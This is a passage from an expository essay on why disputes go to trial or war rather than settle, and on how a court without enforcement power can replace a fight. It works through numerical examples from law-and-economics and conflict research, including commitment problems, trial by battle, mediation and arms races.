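The settlement range is as wide as the total cost of a trial, C. If a trial also brings the two sides benefits worth more than C in total, no settlement payment can leave both better off than going to trial.

Suppose the electrician's insurer gains 25 whenever it fights a claim in public, because other people then bring fewer weak claims. It will pay at most 60 + 10 − 25 = 45, while the shopkeeper wants at least 50, so they go to trial even though they agree on all of these figures.

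A precedent doesn't always have this effect. If a ruling for the shopkeeper would gain her 30 in later cases and cost the insurer the same amount, the settlement goes up but the range stays just as wide. To narrow the range, the benefit has to come at the expense of someone outside the talks, such as future claimants. *Taking a Financial Position in Your Opponent in Litigation* (Choi and Spier, 2016) describes another example, in which a plaintiff who has bet that the defendant's share price will fall demands more to settle.

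The benefit can also be personal. Hubbard treats the satisfaction of having one's day in court as a negative cost. If telling her story in court is worth 25 to the shopkeeper whether she wins or loses, she won't settle for less than 75, and he won't pay more than 70. If she instead wants a public finding that he was careless, that finding would have to be worth more than 33 to her to prevent a settlement, because she has only a 60% chance of getting it. An apology or a public admission might give her some of what she wants without a trial.

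### A trial that prevents later disputes

Suppose two people claim the same land, which earns 100 a year. Each has to spend 30 a year on lawyers to maintain a claim. They can split the year's income, or each can pay another 20 for a trial that permanently decides who owns the land. McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) assume in *Why Go to Court?* that the two can't make a binding agreement about later years.

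If the land will earn money for only one year, a party with probability p of winning gets 100p − 30 by settling and an average of 100p − 50 by going to trial, so both parties settle. If it will earn money for four years, settling every year brings 400p − 120, while a trial in the first year brings an average of 400p − 50. Each party is then 70 better off on average with a trial, whatever its odds, because paying an extra 20 in the first year saves 90 in legal fees over the next three.

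This depends on the assumption about later years. A court will enforce the shopkeeper's agreement to give up her claim forever, but a patent holder can't sign a contract with challengers who haven't appeared yet. McBride and colleagues also model an owner who faces a new challenger in every period. An early win makes later challengers less likely to succeed, so a trial becomes more attractive the more the owner cares about the future.

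An experiment with 144 students gave the theory mixed support. When one side had a 75% chance of winning, longer disputes led to more trials, as predicted. But 58% of the weaker players in the long disputes didn't contest the claim, although under the theory they should have. With even odds, longer disputes led to more trials only in an extra session in which the screen showed the average payoff of each choice. So people seem to respond to the incentive when someone calculates the payoffs for them, as lawyers may do in real disputes.

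### Suing without planning to go to trial

Some plaintiffs sue even though a trial would cost them more than they expect to win. Such a plaintiff may still get paid, but the economist Rasmusen points out that she can't demand money merely because a trial would cost the defendant even more, since she has no reason to carry out a threat to go to trial.

Suppose the shopkeeper has a 5% chance of winning 100, so after her costs a trial would lose her 5 on average. Filing is free, but the electrician has to spend 3 on an answer or lose the full 100 by default. Both know she will drop the case if he answers, but he will still pay her up to 3 to avoid the expense. David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell published this explanation in 1985. Bebchuk replies in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (1987) that defendants often have to spend very little before the plaintiff must spend something too.

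Bebchuk's own explanation is that the defendant can't tell which plaintiffs are bluffing. Bluffers never go to trial, but their presence lowers the defendant's best offer, so more of the sound claims go to trial. Suppose the value of a trial to plaintiffs with sound claims, after their own costs, is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a trial costs the two sides 20 in total. If every claim is sound, the defendant's best offer is 20, and 80% of cases go to trial. If 10% of plaintiffs are bluffing, his best offer drops to about 9, and 91% of the sound claims go to trial. If more than a sixth are bluffing, he offers nothing.

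In 1996, Bebchuk argued that a plaintiff can make a weak threat believable by spending money in stages. Suppose a shopkeeper has a claim against an electrician worth 8 on average, and a trial costs each side 10, half of it before the final stage. Once she has spent her first 5, finishing the case is worth 8 − 5 = 3 to her, and he would pay up to 8 + 5 = 13 to avoid it. If they split the difference, she gets 8. That is more than the 5 she must spend to get there, so he may as well pay her at the start.

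Schwartz and Wickelgren (2009), in *Advantage Defendant*, reply that this result depends on how the two sides bargain. If they can keep trading offers, her option to finish the case guarantees her 3 but no share of his savings. She wouldn't spend 5 to get 3, so he can ignore her. Hubbard objects that this fits talks before a lawsuit better than talks during one, when both sides' legal bills grow as they bargain.

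Grundfest and Huang argue in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* that a weak claim can also be worth pursuing for the information it might produce. Suppose the same claim is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, and the shopkeeper can find out which by spending the first 2 of her 10 in legal costs. If it is worth 0, she drops the case and loses 2. If it is worth 16, she spends the remaining 8 and comes out 6 ahead. On average she gains 2, although she would lose 2 on average by taking every such case to trial.

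A defendant who could commit never to settle would give these plaintiffs no reason to sue. *An Alternative to Iqbal* presents such a commitment as an alternative to the stricter standard for complaints that the US Supreme Court adopted in *Twombly* and *Iqbal*. But the defendant would then have to go to trial against plaintiffs with good claims too.

### Lawyers and insurers

The person who decides whether to settle may not be the one who pays for a trial. Suppose the shopkeeper's lawyer takes a third of whatever she recovers and pays the trial costs of 10. A trial is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to the lawyer, who would rather settle for anything above 30. The shopkeeper gets two-thirds of the award and pays no costs, so she wants more than 60. A lawyer paid by the hour has an incentive to go to trial, because a trial brings in more fees.

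Insurance can create a similar conflict. Suppose the shopkeeper has an even chance of winning 200, and the electrician's insurance covers only the first 100. She offers to settle for 100. A trial would cost the insurer 50 + 10 = 60 on average, so it refuses. But a trial would also cost the electrician 50 on average, for a total of 110, so he and the insurer together would be better off accepting. If he has money of his own, he could add some to the insurer's offer.

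Lawyers' own interests may also explain why the forecasts in Mexico City had almost no effect when only the lawyers saw them.

### Deals that nobody enforces

Fearon's 1995 article listed indivisible prizes as a separate cause of war. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that they are a commitment problem. Suppose two states want a holy site that they can't divide. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the site's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the stronger state and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the weaker one. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer it.

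But if the weaker state loses the lottery, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.32 to it, so it will fight unless something stops it. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves money only if the loser can't go back to court.

Powell's central case is a shift in power. Suppose a rising state would win a war against a declining one with probability 0.4 today but 0.7 next year, and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. A war today is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the declining state. If it waits, it will have to give its rival 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to keep the peace, which leaves it 0.44, so it attacks now if it cares enough about the future.

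Both states would prefer a permanent even split to war today, which is worth only 0.32 to the rising state. But next year the rising state could get 0.56 by fighting, so it would break the agreement. In general, a deal fails if the shift in power is larger than the losses that peace would avoid. Here the value of war to the rising state increases by 0.24, while peace avoids losses of only 0.2.

Powell finds the same problem in two other situations. If attacking first is a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives that advantage to its rival. And if two states bargain over a mountain pass, whoever gets the pass will be stronger in the next negotiation.

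States may also fight because peace is expensive. If deterring each other costs more than a war would destroy, at least one of them may prefer war, even if the balance of power never changes. The landowners had the same reason to go to court, since settling meant paying lawyers every year.

Better information doesn't remove these causes and can even make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain fought Germany after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. Ignorance also doesn't easily explain long civil wars, since both sides usually know each other's strength after a few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

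A commitment problem alone doesn't easily explain why many long wars end in a negotiated peace. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) combines it with private information. If weak rebels accept a modest offer, they reveal their weakness, and the government can then cut the offer. So they refuse, and the government learns about their strength through fighting, until it is willing to make an offer that even strong rebels would accept.

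The electrician doesn't have this problem, because a court will hold the shopkeeper to their settlement even if she learns how easily he gave in or her business later doubles in size. The settlement could still fail if he goes bankrupt before paying. Where nobody enforces agreements, a change in either side's strength can undo a court's ruling as easily as a settlement.

### What would cure each cause

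Information could solve the first problem in the table, but the last ones need enforcement. The two sides can share evidence or change how they pay their lawyers, but wanting to keep a promise doesn't make it binding.

| Cause | Main cure | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing plaintiffs | Information | The defendant learns which claims are sound |
| Stalling | Price | Delay costs the defendant as much as it costs the plaintiff |
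| Suits that exploit the cost of answering | Price | The plaintiff pays for the defendant's first response |
| Lawyers and insurers | Price | Whoever decides also bears the cost of a trial |
| Benefits outside the case | Price, in part | A larger payment or an apology replaces some of the benefit |
| Recurring disputes | Enforcement | A settlement binds both sides in later years |
| Indivisible prizes | Enforcement | The loser of a lottery has to accept the result |
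| Shifting power | Enforcement | The stronger side has to keep its earlier promise |

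## When a court can take the place of a fight

The shopkeeper could take the electrician to court without his consent, and the state would enforce the judgment. Two countries, or any other parties that no state controls, have to agree to use a court, and the loser then decides whether to obey it. So a court can replace their fight only if both expect to do better there than by fighting, and if the loser still prefers obeying the ruling to fighting.

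### What each side will accept

A fight and a trial are both lotteries over the same prize. Suppose A and B both want the prize, which is worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability f, and the fight reduces their payoffs by c_A and c_B. If they go to court, A wins with probability r, and the case reduces their payoffs by k_A and k_B.

A fight is worth f − c_A to A, and a trial is worth r − k_A. B expects 1 − f − c_B from a fight and 1 − r − k_B from a trial. Both prefer the court when

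f − (c_A − k_A) < r < f + (c_B − k_B)

The width of this range is the total amount they save by going to court instead of fighting.

Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.7, the fight would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15, and a trial would cost each of them 0.02. Then both sides will accept a trial only if r, A's chance of winning it, is between 0.62 and 0.83. A court that gives both sides an even chance is worth only 0.48 to A, who can get 0.60 by fighting, so A will refuse to go. An even-handed court could attract A only if fighting cost A more than 0.22.

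A court can stay inside the range by issuing a forecast-anchored ruling, which matches the predicted result of the fight it replaces. The forecast doesn't have to be exact. In this example, a court aiming at 0.70 can be 0.08 too low or 0.13 too high before one side would rather fight. The safest target is the middle of the range, 0.725, which is slightly better for A than the forecast because B has more to lose from a fight. The court can also use this leeway to consider who is in the right, as long as r stays inside the range.

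### What each side will obey

If the court gives everything to B, A has nothing and has already paid for the trial, but it can still start a fight worth 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If the court gives everything to A, B can start one worth 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. The loser will therefore fight in either case, even if both sides were sincere when they agreed to the trial.

The two AI systems could each deposit a bond beforehand with a third party that neither can rob, and lose it if they disobey the court's ruling. Each bond has to be larger than what that system would gain by fighting instead of accepting the ruling.

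| Ruling | Bond needed from A | Bond needed from B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | None | More than 0.15 |
| Everything to B | More than 0.60 | None |
| 70% to A, 30% to B | None | None |
| 50% to each | More than 0.10 | None |

If the court will give everything to one side, both sides have to deposit their bonds before they know who will lose. A has to put up more than 60% of the value of the prize, and may not have that much. Without the bonds, every trial would end in a fight, so neither side would pay for one.

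A 70–30 division needs no bond because each side already has more than it could expect from a fight. The same is true of any division that gives A between 60% and 85%. That range is slightly wider than the one both would accept before the trial, because they have already paid the court costs by the time of the ruling. So if the court divides the prize, both sides will obey any division they would have accepted in advance, unless their strength changes in the meantime.

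That is a strong reason for a court without an army to divide the prize. If the prize can't be split, one side can keep it and pay the other for its share. If payment is impossible too, the two sides are left with a lottery and the commitment problem Powell described, and they need a bond or someone else to enforce the result.

### When a cheaper contest wastes more

Replacing a fight with a cheaper court doesn't always save money, because people settle less when the alternative is cheaper. Cutting the cost of trials has the same effect. The trial-rate formula, 1 − C/(wJ), applies to fights as well as trials. With w = 0.4 and J = 100, it gives these results.

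| Cost of the contest (C) | Share of disputes that reach it | Average waste per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12.5% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 37.5% | 9.4 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 |

Replacing a fight that costs 25 with a court that costs 4 reduces the average waste from 9.4 to 3.6, even though the two sides use the court far more often than they would have fought. But reducing the cost of a contest from 35 to 20 raises the average waste from 4.4 to 10.

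A court wastes less than the fight it replaces only if their costs add up to less than wJ, which is 40 here. A court has to cost less than 15 to improve on a fight that costs 25, and less than 5 to improve on one that costs 35. If a fight would cost 40 or more, everyone already settles, and any court adds waste.

These figures include only what the two sides spend or lose. A war also harms people outside the dispute, so replacing it with a court may be worthwhile even if the two sides together waste more. If the court that costs 4 could also order discovery, and this reduced w to 0.1, it would hear 60% of disputes instead of 90%, and the waste would fall to 2.4.

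### Fighting with sticks

Medieval English courts kept the fight but made it smaller. *Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) describes how judges decided land disputes between the Norman Conquest and 1179. If the evidence didn't show who owned the land, each side sent a champion, usually hired, to fight with a short club and a small shield. A champion could surrender by crying "craven", and the side that already held the land won if its champion was still standing when the stars came out. The historian M. J. Russell found only one land dispute in which a champion died.

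The king then ordered the sheriff to give the winner the land, so neither side needed a bond. Because the king enforced the result, trial by battle is better evidence of how people settle before a fight that uses few resources than of whether they would freely choose such a fight.

Trial by battle could be expensive for people who hired champions. One abbot promised Henry of Fernberg £20, part of it on condition that he struck his opponent at least once. Another hired seven champions to leave his opponent with a second-rate one. In Leeson's model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on champions. If the land is worth 100 to one side and 60 to the other, they spend about 23 and 14, and the side that values it more wins 62.5% of the time. If it is worth 100 to both, they spend 25 each, which together is half the land's value.

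Leeson argues that trial by battle therefore worked as a rough auction that tended to give land to whoever valued it more, when land was hard to sell because lords and heirs had to consent. It also cost less than an ordinary auction, in which the first side would have had to bid just over 60 to win.

The model also predicts that most disputes will settle once both sides know which champions they face, because they then know roughly who will win. Russell found 598 cases from 1200 to 1250 that mention trial by battle. The two sides formally pledged to fight in 226 of them, and the champions fought in 123. Leeson concludes that people settled nearly 80% of the time.

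The 80% figure is probably too high. Some battles didn't happen because someone died or failed to appear, and some records are missing. Russell thought fuller records would put the figure between two-thirds and three-quarters. At least 82 of the 123 fights were in criminal cases, which Leeson's theory doesn't cover. Once the two sides had pledged to fight, their champions fought 54% of the time, so knowing the champions prevented fewer fights than the 80% suggests.

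The fight would have given everything to one side, but the settlements often gave something to both. In one case, Juliana de Shobnall and Godfrey de Shobnall settled after their champions had entered the arena. She got an acre at once and 20 shillings, and he kept the rest of the land for life, after which it would go to her. In another, the two champions sat down exhausted, and their employers agreed that Edward, a knight, would keep the land and pay Prior Robert 19 shillings a year. The prior could have demanded much more if he had known that Edward's champion had gone blind during the fight.

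### Deciding fewer cases for higher stakes

A court can also save money by hearing fewer cases. In *A Simple Proposal to Halve Litigation Costs*, Rosenberg and Shavell (2005) suggest that courts dismiss half of all cases at random and double the damages in the rest. If the shopkeeper has a 60% chance of winning 100 at an ordinary trial, under this rule she would have a 50% chance of getting a trial and, if she got one, a 60% chance of winning 200. Her average award would still be 60, but each side's average trial costs would fall from 10 to 5.

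This halves the cost of disputes that won't settle, but doubling the damages makes people less likely to settle. In the main screening example, half the cases go to trial and the two sides spend an average of 10 per dispute. Under the proposal, 75% of the selected cases go to trial. Since the court has dismissed the other half, it tries 37.5% of all disputes, and average spending falls by a quarter, to 7.5. If a trial cost 30 instead of 20, spending would rise from 7.5 to 9.4.

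People may also spend more on a case worth twice as much. In the earlier example, where the chance of winning depended on each side's share of the spending, each side spent 10 on a claim for 100. On a claim for 200, each would spend 20, which would cancel the whole saving in the cases that don't settle.

*Double or Nothing Lawsuits* proposes a voluntary version for small harms, such as damage from a neighbor's party. The injured person could take the complaint to an official office, which would cancel or double it, each with a 50% chance. Suppose the shopkeeper is certain to win 8 but a trial would cost her 10, so her claim isn't worth taking to court. If she gambles and the office doubles it, she can win 16 and keep 6 after costs, so the claim is now worth 3 on average. This gives the neighbor a reason to settle or to keep the noise down, but some claims that would never have reached court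 now will.

Random dismissal works only if a state can enforce it. If a court without an army dismissed A's claim by lot, A could still start a fight worth 0.60. Statistical adjudication would be easier to accept because it doesn't dismiss any claim by lot. The court tries a sample of similar claims and uses the results to set awards for the others. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (2025) credits Michael Saks and Peter Blanck with the first sustained academic proposal for it, in 1992. The method requires many similar claims, so it would be little help with a single border dispute.

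### Limiting what either side can lose

People who go to trial sometimes sign a contract that limits the result. In a high-low agreement, the defendant promises to pay at least a certain amount, and the plaintiff promises to accept no more than a higher amount.

*Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) describes the case of Delbert Sanders, whose pickup truck caught fire after a semitrailer hit it in 2004. The defendants admitted liability but disputed the severity of his back injury. They offered $500,000, and he demanded $1.3 million. Before the verdict, the two sides agreed that he would receive at least $300,000 and at most $1.5 million. The jury awarded him $5.25 million, so the defendants paid the agreed maximum of $1.5 million.

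In their model, two sides who are too optimistic to settle can still agree to limit their risk. If the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at p₁ and the defendant puts it at p₂, the best gap between the high and low payments is

ln[(1/p₂ − 1)/(1/p₁ − 1)] ÷ (a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly each side dislikes risk. The gap is larger when they disagree more and smaller when they dislike risk more. If the formula gives a gap wider than the one between the court's own possible awards, they have no use for an agreement.

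An agreement like this can cause a trial. Suppose a plaintiff puts her chance of winning 200 at 0.7, an insurer puts it at 0.4, and a trial costs each of them 7.5. The insurer is risk-neutral, but the plaintiff is risk-averse, with a₁ = 0.01, so a 70% chance of 200 is worth only about 93 to her. After subtracting her trial costs, she will settle for anything above 85.5. The insurer expects a trial to cost it 80 in damages plus 7.5 in trial costs, so it will pay up to 87.5, and they can settle for 86.5.

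Now suppose they can also agree that she will get 27 if she loses and 152 if she wins. After costs, she values that trial at about 89 and the insurer expects it to cost 84.5, so both prefer it to settling for 86.5. As with the cheaper contests in the table, people have less reason to avoid a trial when it is less frightening.

Prescott and colleagues also studied a large American insurer's records of claims that closed between 2004 and early 2009. They found 246 high-low agreements, with an average low of about $44,000 and an average high of about $161,000. Of these, 99 went to trial or arbitration, and the rest settled completely. The insurer paid the agreed low in 15% of the 99 cases and the agreed high in another 15%. About two-thirds of the payments fell in between, so the limits usually didn't change the result.

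The researchers couldn't test the model directly because they couldn't observe how optimistic the two sides were or how much they disliked risk. But they found that high-low talks and agreements were more likely in cases that were cheap to litigate and hard to predict, which is consistent with the model. The data come from only one insurer, but they show that opponents who can't agree on a payment can still agree on limits. Prescott and Spier (2016) argue more generally in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement* that settlement covers a continuum of partial agreements, and that parties don't have to choose between a full trial and a full settlement.

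Limiting what the court can award could also help get both sides to obey it. Suppose A and B agree that A will get 80% of the prize if the court thinks A has the better claim, and 65% if it thinks B does. After court costs, A ends up with at least 0.63, compared with 0.60 from a fight, and B ends up with at least 0.18, compared with 0.15. Either ruling leaves both sides better off than a fight would, so the court can decide the case on its merits and neither side needs to post a bond.

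### Courts for countries

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, has roughly the same problem as A and B. It can decide a case only if both countries have consented in some form, and it has no army or police. The United Nations Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto enforcement.

Two cases from 1986 show how the kind of ruling can affect whether the parties obey it. Burkina Faso and Mali had taken a border dispute to the court, then fought over it for several days in December 1985 while the case was pending. The court divided the disputed area roughly equally, and both accepted the result. In the other case, the court ordered the United States to stop supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and to pay compensation. The United States refused, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling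 on it to comply. The cases differ in many other ways, including the strength of the losing side, but they fit the obedience condition.

Studies of how often countries obey international court rulings also have a selection problem. Countries are more likely to agree to a trial when they can live with losing it, so a high rate of obedience may be weak evidence of what would happen if they took their most serious disputes to court.

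Making an international court stronger can also discourage settlement. In a 2010 model by Michael Gilligan, Leslie Johns and Peter Rosendorff, countries have private information about the quality of their legal claims. When the court is stronger, they reveal less in negotiations and settle less often before trial. They also take more risks over valuable assets, which can lead to a fight if the court declines to hear the case.

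The trial-rate formula gives a similar result for settlement. Suppose a trial costs 10 in total, w = 0.4 and J = 100. If the loser obeys only half the time, any award is worth half as much on average, and 50% of disputes go to trial. If the loser always obeys, the share rises to 75%. Gilligan, Johns and Rosendorff recommend making international law more precise whenever a court becomes stronger. In the formula, reducing w to 0.2 would bring the trial rate back to 50%.

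### Why not just settle?

If A and B both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.7, they can divide the prize 70–30 themselves and save the court costs. So it may seem that rational parties who know f don't need a court, and that those who don't know f can't tell whether to accept one.

But a court can be most useful to parties who disagree about f. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a fight at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.6. A wants at least 80% of the prize, and B will give up at most 75%, so they can't settle. Both would still agree to a court that divides the prize according to its own estimate of f, because each expects the court's estimate to match its own. After costs, A expects 88% of the prize from the court and B expects 38%, compared with 80% and 25% from a fight.

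If the court then rules 70–30 in A's favor, B obeys, but A still thinks a fight is worth 0.80. A will obey only if the court's evidence persuades it that its chance of winning is below 0.8, or if it has deposited a bond of more than 0.10. The court therefore has to show how it reached its estimate. Neither side can have grounds to accuse it of working for the other, so a forecast from A's own generals wouldn't do.

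Parties who do agree about f still have to decide how to divide the prize. Without a court, any share for A between 60% and 85% is better for both than a fight, so they have a quarter of the prize to argue over. If they know that a court would award A 70%, A won't take less than 68% and B won't give up more than 72%. They then have only 4% of the prize to argue over, and can settle without going to court. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, makes the general point that if talks fail, arming leaves the two sides with different outcomes than litigation does, and so leads to different deals.

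Fully informed parties can also fail to settle because talks are expensive and the costs don't match their bargaining power, as in a 2017 model by Luca Anderlini, Leonardo Felli and Giovanni Immordino that Hubbard describes. Suppose talks would cost A 0.05, and B bargains so well that A expects to get only 61%. Negotiating would leave A with 0.56, so it would rather fight for 0.60. A court that awards A 70% leaves it with 0.68 after costs, which gives A a reason to choose the court.

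Finally, a private deal may need someone to enforce it later. If A and B divide the prize 70–30 and A then becomes strong enough to win a fight with probability 0.9, fighting for the whole prize is worth 0.80 to A. A bond of more than 0.10 would stop A from fighting, but someone has to decide whether A has broken the deal. A will deny it, B may accuse A falsely to collect the bond, and neither will trust the other to judge.

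## How rulings that follow strength change behaviour beforehand

If a court bases its ruling on a forecast of who would win a fight, both sides have a reason to spend more on improving their chances before the dispute reaches the court. When the court gives A 70% of the prize because A would probably have won, A is rewarded for the strength of its army even though the army never fought. So far we have treated f, A's chance of winning a fight, as fixed, but it depends on what each side spends. The two sides may avoid every fight and still waste much of the prize's value on this spending.

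### An arms race without a war

Let the prize be worth V, and suppose A spends a on strength and B spends b. A would win a fight with probability a/(a + b), so that is also the share the court gives it. This is the standard contest model, which Leeson applied to hired champions. A chooses a to maximize

V × a/(a + b) − a

and keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its award, which happens when Vb/(a + b)² = 1. B faces the same condition with a and b swapped. They therefore spend equal amounts, V/4 each. With V = 100 that is 25 each, as in the medieval land disputes, although they would have received the same shares if neither had spent anything.

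The court could give strength only a weight m and base the rest of the award on a fixed entitlement, e, such as A's share under a treaty. A then gets

m × a/(a + b) + (1 − m) × e

of the prize, and each side spends mV/4. The earlier lawsuit in which each side spent 10 on a claim for 100 has the same form, with m = 0.4.

Setting m to zero risks driving a side away from the court, because a side will refuse the court if its award falls too far below what it expects from a fight. It can plan to refuse when it decides how much to arm.

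Suppose a fight would cost each side 10, the court is free, and A and B have equal entitlements. If m = 0.25, each should spend 6.25 and end up with 43.75. But if B spends 6.25, A could secretly spend 18.75 and have a 75% chance of winning. Fighting would then leave A with 75 − 18.75 − 10 = 46.25, which is more than 43.75, so A arms and fights. With equal entitlements, neither side gains from secretly arming and fighting if a fight costs each side at least (V/2)(1 − √m)².

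The table gives the lowest weight that keeps both sides in court when V = 100, and what each then spends on strength.

| Cost of a fight to each side | Lowest m, equal entitlements | Spending by each | Lowest m, A entitled to 20% | Spending by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 16 | 0.94 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 7.6 | 0.71 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 3.4 | 0.49 | 12.2 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.6 |

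The more destructive a fight would be, the less the court has to reward strength. When a fight would destroy little, or when the law gives one side much less than it could take by force, the court can hardly reduce arming.

Private settlements have the same problem. If A and B split the savings from peace evenly, each extra percentage point in A's chance of winning gives it another percentage point of the prize, so m is 1. Skaperdas treats arming and spending on lawsuits as the same kind of effort and shows that the rule for dividing the prize has real economic effects. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* finds that the more a rule responds to what each side would get from war, the more both sides arm. If the sides have a lot to gain from trading with each other, some rules can support peace without arms.

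### Asking each side how strong it is

In the contest model, the court can see how strong both sides are. A court that can't see this has to ask them, and a weak side will want to claim that it is strong.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, work out what a neutral third party can do when it has no information of its own. Each of two sides is either strong or weak, and only that side knows which. Each reports its strength to the third party in confidence, and the third party either proposes a division or walks out, which leads to war.

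Suppose 40% of sides are strong and the rest are weak, the prize is worth 100, and a war destroys 20 of it. A strong side beats a weak one 75% of the time, and sides of equal strength each win half the time. When a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side gets 60 on average and the weak side gets 20. Two equally strong sides get 40 each on average.

If the third party always gave 50 each to two sides that both claim to be strong, weak sides would lie and claim to be strong. So it has to walk out on some of these pairs. A weak side that lies then risks fighting a strong opponent, and that war is worth only 20 to it. To minimise wars in this example, the third party has to walk out on 62.5% of these pairs. This is wasteful, because those sides are telling the truth and both would prefer an even split.

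An arbitrator who could enforce the result would give a strong side 57.5 against a weak one. A mediator, who can only make suggestions, can't propose that split openly, because a strong side that knew its opponent was weak would fight for 60. The mediator can instead suggest 60–40 three times out of four and 50–50 the rest of the time. A strong side offered 50 doesn't know whether its opponent is weak or strong. The two are equally likely here, so a war would be worth (60 + 40)/2 = 50 on average, and accepting is no worse than fighting.

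The strong side gets 57.5 on average with either the mediator or the arbitrator, and both prevent the same number of wars. Hörner and colleagues prove this more generally. However, the mediator has to keep its promise to walk out, because if both sides expect it to relent and offer 50–50, lying becomes profitable again.

### When the sides choose whether to arm

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds an earlier stage in which each side secretly decides whether to become strong. It compares no talks with direct talks and with confidential mediation.

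Suppose arming costs 6 in the example above. With no talks, a strong side demands 60, a weak side gives way, and two strong sides fight. Before subtracting that cost, an armed side does 10 better than an unarmed one if it avoids war, and no better if it fights. Arming is therefore worth exactly its cost when an armed side fights 40% of the time. Because an armed side fights exactly when its opponent is also armed, 40% of sides arm, and 16% of disputes lead to war.

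Suppose direct talks let one armed pair in ten make peace. If 40% of sides still armed, the chance of war would fall to 14.4%. But the talks make arming safer, so more sides arm, until an armed side again fights 40% of the time. At that point 44% are armed, and the chance of war is 0.44 × 0.4, or about 18%.

| Procedure | Chance of war if 40% are armed | Share who arm when they expect the procedure | Chance of war then |
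|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| Direct talks | 14.4% | 44% | 17.8% |
| Confidential mediation | 10% | 36% | 10.9% |

Mediation reduces arming because weak sides sometimes get 50 against a strong opponent instead of 40. The mediator tries only to prevent war in the current dispute, but the most efficient way to do that is to remove the reward for pretending to be strong, which also reduces the reward for being strong. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no other procedure does better in their model unless it can use outside money or its own information. Gianluca Esposito, an experienced mediator of the Council of Europe, confirmed to them that mediators understand the value of a believable threat to quit.

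This result may be too delicate to rely on. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a version of the mediation game in which a computer ran the best possible program and the players knew its rules. Players were more honest with the computer than with each other, but they did not make peace more often.

This kind of mediation proved fragile in the laboratory partly because a strong side offered 50 does equally well by accepting or fighting. If even a few weak sides claim to be strong, an offer of 50 makes it more likely that the opponent is weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. Weaker players also lost little by lying. Two-thirds of them lost no more than 5% of their payoff through their choices, so they had little reason to learn to play as the theory predicts. Casella and colleagues point out that this is the same kind of mediation that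 limits arming in theory.

### What no procedure can do

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), show that no procedure can rule out war if strength is private information, the losses from war are small enough, and either side can reject the final deal. Their method resembles Myerson and Satterthwaite's, and it covers every possible order of offers, threats and mediation.

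The example above shows why. As with the electricians, a procedure that settles every dispute without checking anyone's claims must give weak and strong sides the same average of 50. But with 40% of sides armed, a strong side expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from war, more than the procedure gives it. If a war destroyed 30 instead of 20, a strong side would expect only 45.5, so an even split would settle every dispute.

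Fey and Ramsay find that outside money can help. An outsider who added 4 to the prize could give each side 52 and prevent every war. But once the sides expect 52 whether or not they are armed, they have no reason to arm except to attack. An armed side would get 60 − 6 = 54 by fighting an unarmed one, so the outsider would have to add 8, to give each side 54, to prevent both arming and war.

The limit is less strict when the private information is about the costs of war rather than strength. B's costs don't affect what A would get from a fight, so A can accept the same deal whatever B's costs are, and some procedures never lead to war. By the same reasoning, a mediator gains nothing by hiding B's costs from A.

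It would be hard to stop rewarding strength altogether. Fey and Ramsay cite a 1990 proof by Jeffrey Banks that when only one side has private information, that side gets more from a peaceful settlement the stronger it is, whatever the bargaining procedure.

### Gaming the forecast

A court that measures strength instead of asking about it gives both sides a reason to distort the measurements. Meirowitz and colleagues mention Soviet jets that carried fake missiles in parades and cardboard tanks that Serbs placed in their towns during NATO air strikes. Such tricks are already useful when they frighten an opponent. They would be more useful if a court's measurements directly determined each side's share of the prize.

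Suppose the court counts tanks, and a cardboard tank costs half as much as a real one. In the contest model, each side's award depends on its share of the tanks, so each still spends 25 but buys twice as many. They waste as much as before, and the court's forecast of who would win a fight is now worthless. If B quietly buys a few real tanks, it can win a fight against A's cardboard ones and will refuse an even split. The same can happen with real tanks. If the court counts tanks but drones win battles, both sides will buy too many tanks.

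A side may also hide its strength. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning an open fight but an 85% chance if it surprises B, and would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A can expect to get 75% of the prize on average from a surprise attack, so it will refuse a 70–30 ruling. If A tells the court about the surprise in confidence, the court could award it 80%. But B would then wonder why the award was so high and start looking for what A is hiding.

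Random audits could deter bluffing without a threat of war. In the mediation example, suppose an inspector checks one in ten claims of strength and reports only to the mediator. A side caught lying forfeits a bond. Pretending to be armed saves the 6 that real arms would cost, so with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the bond has to be more than 60. The mediator would never need to walk out, because the bond would replace war as the punishment for lying. About 29% of sides would still arm, but none would fight.

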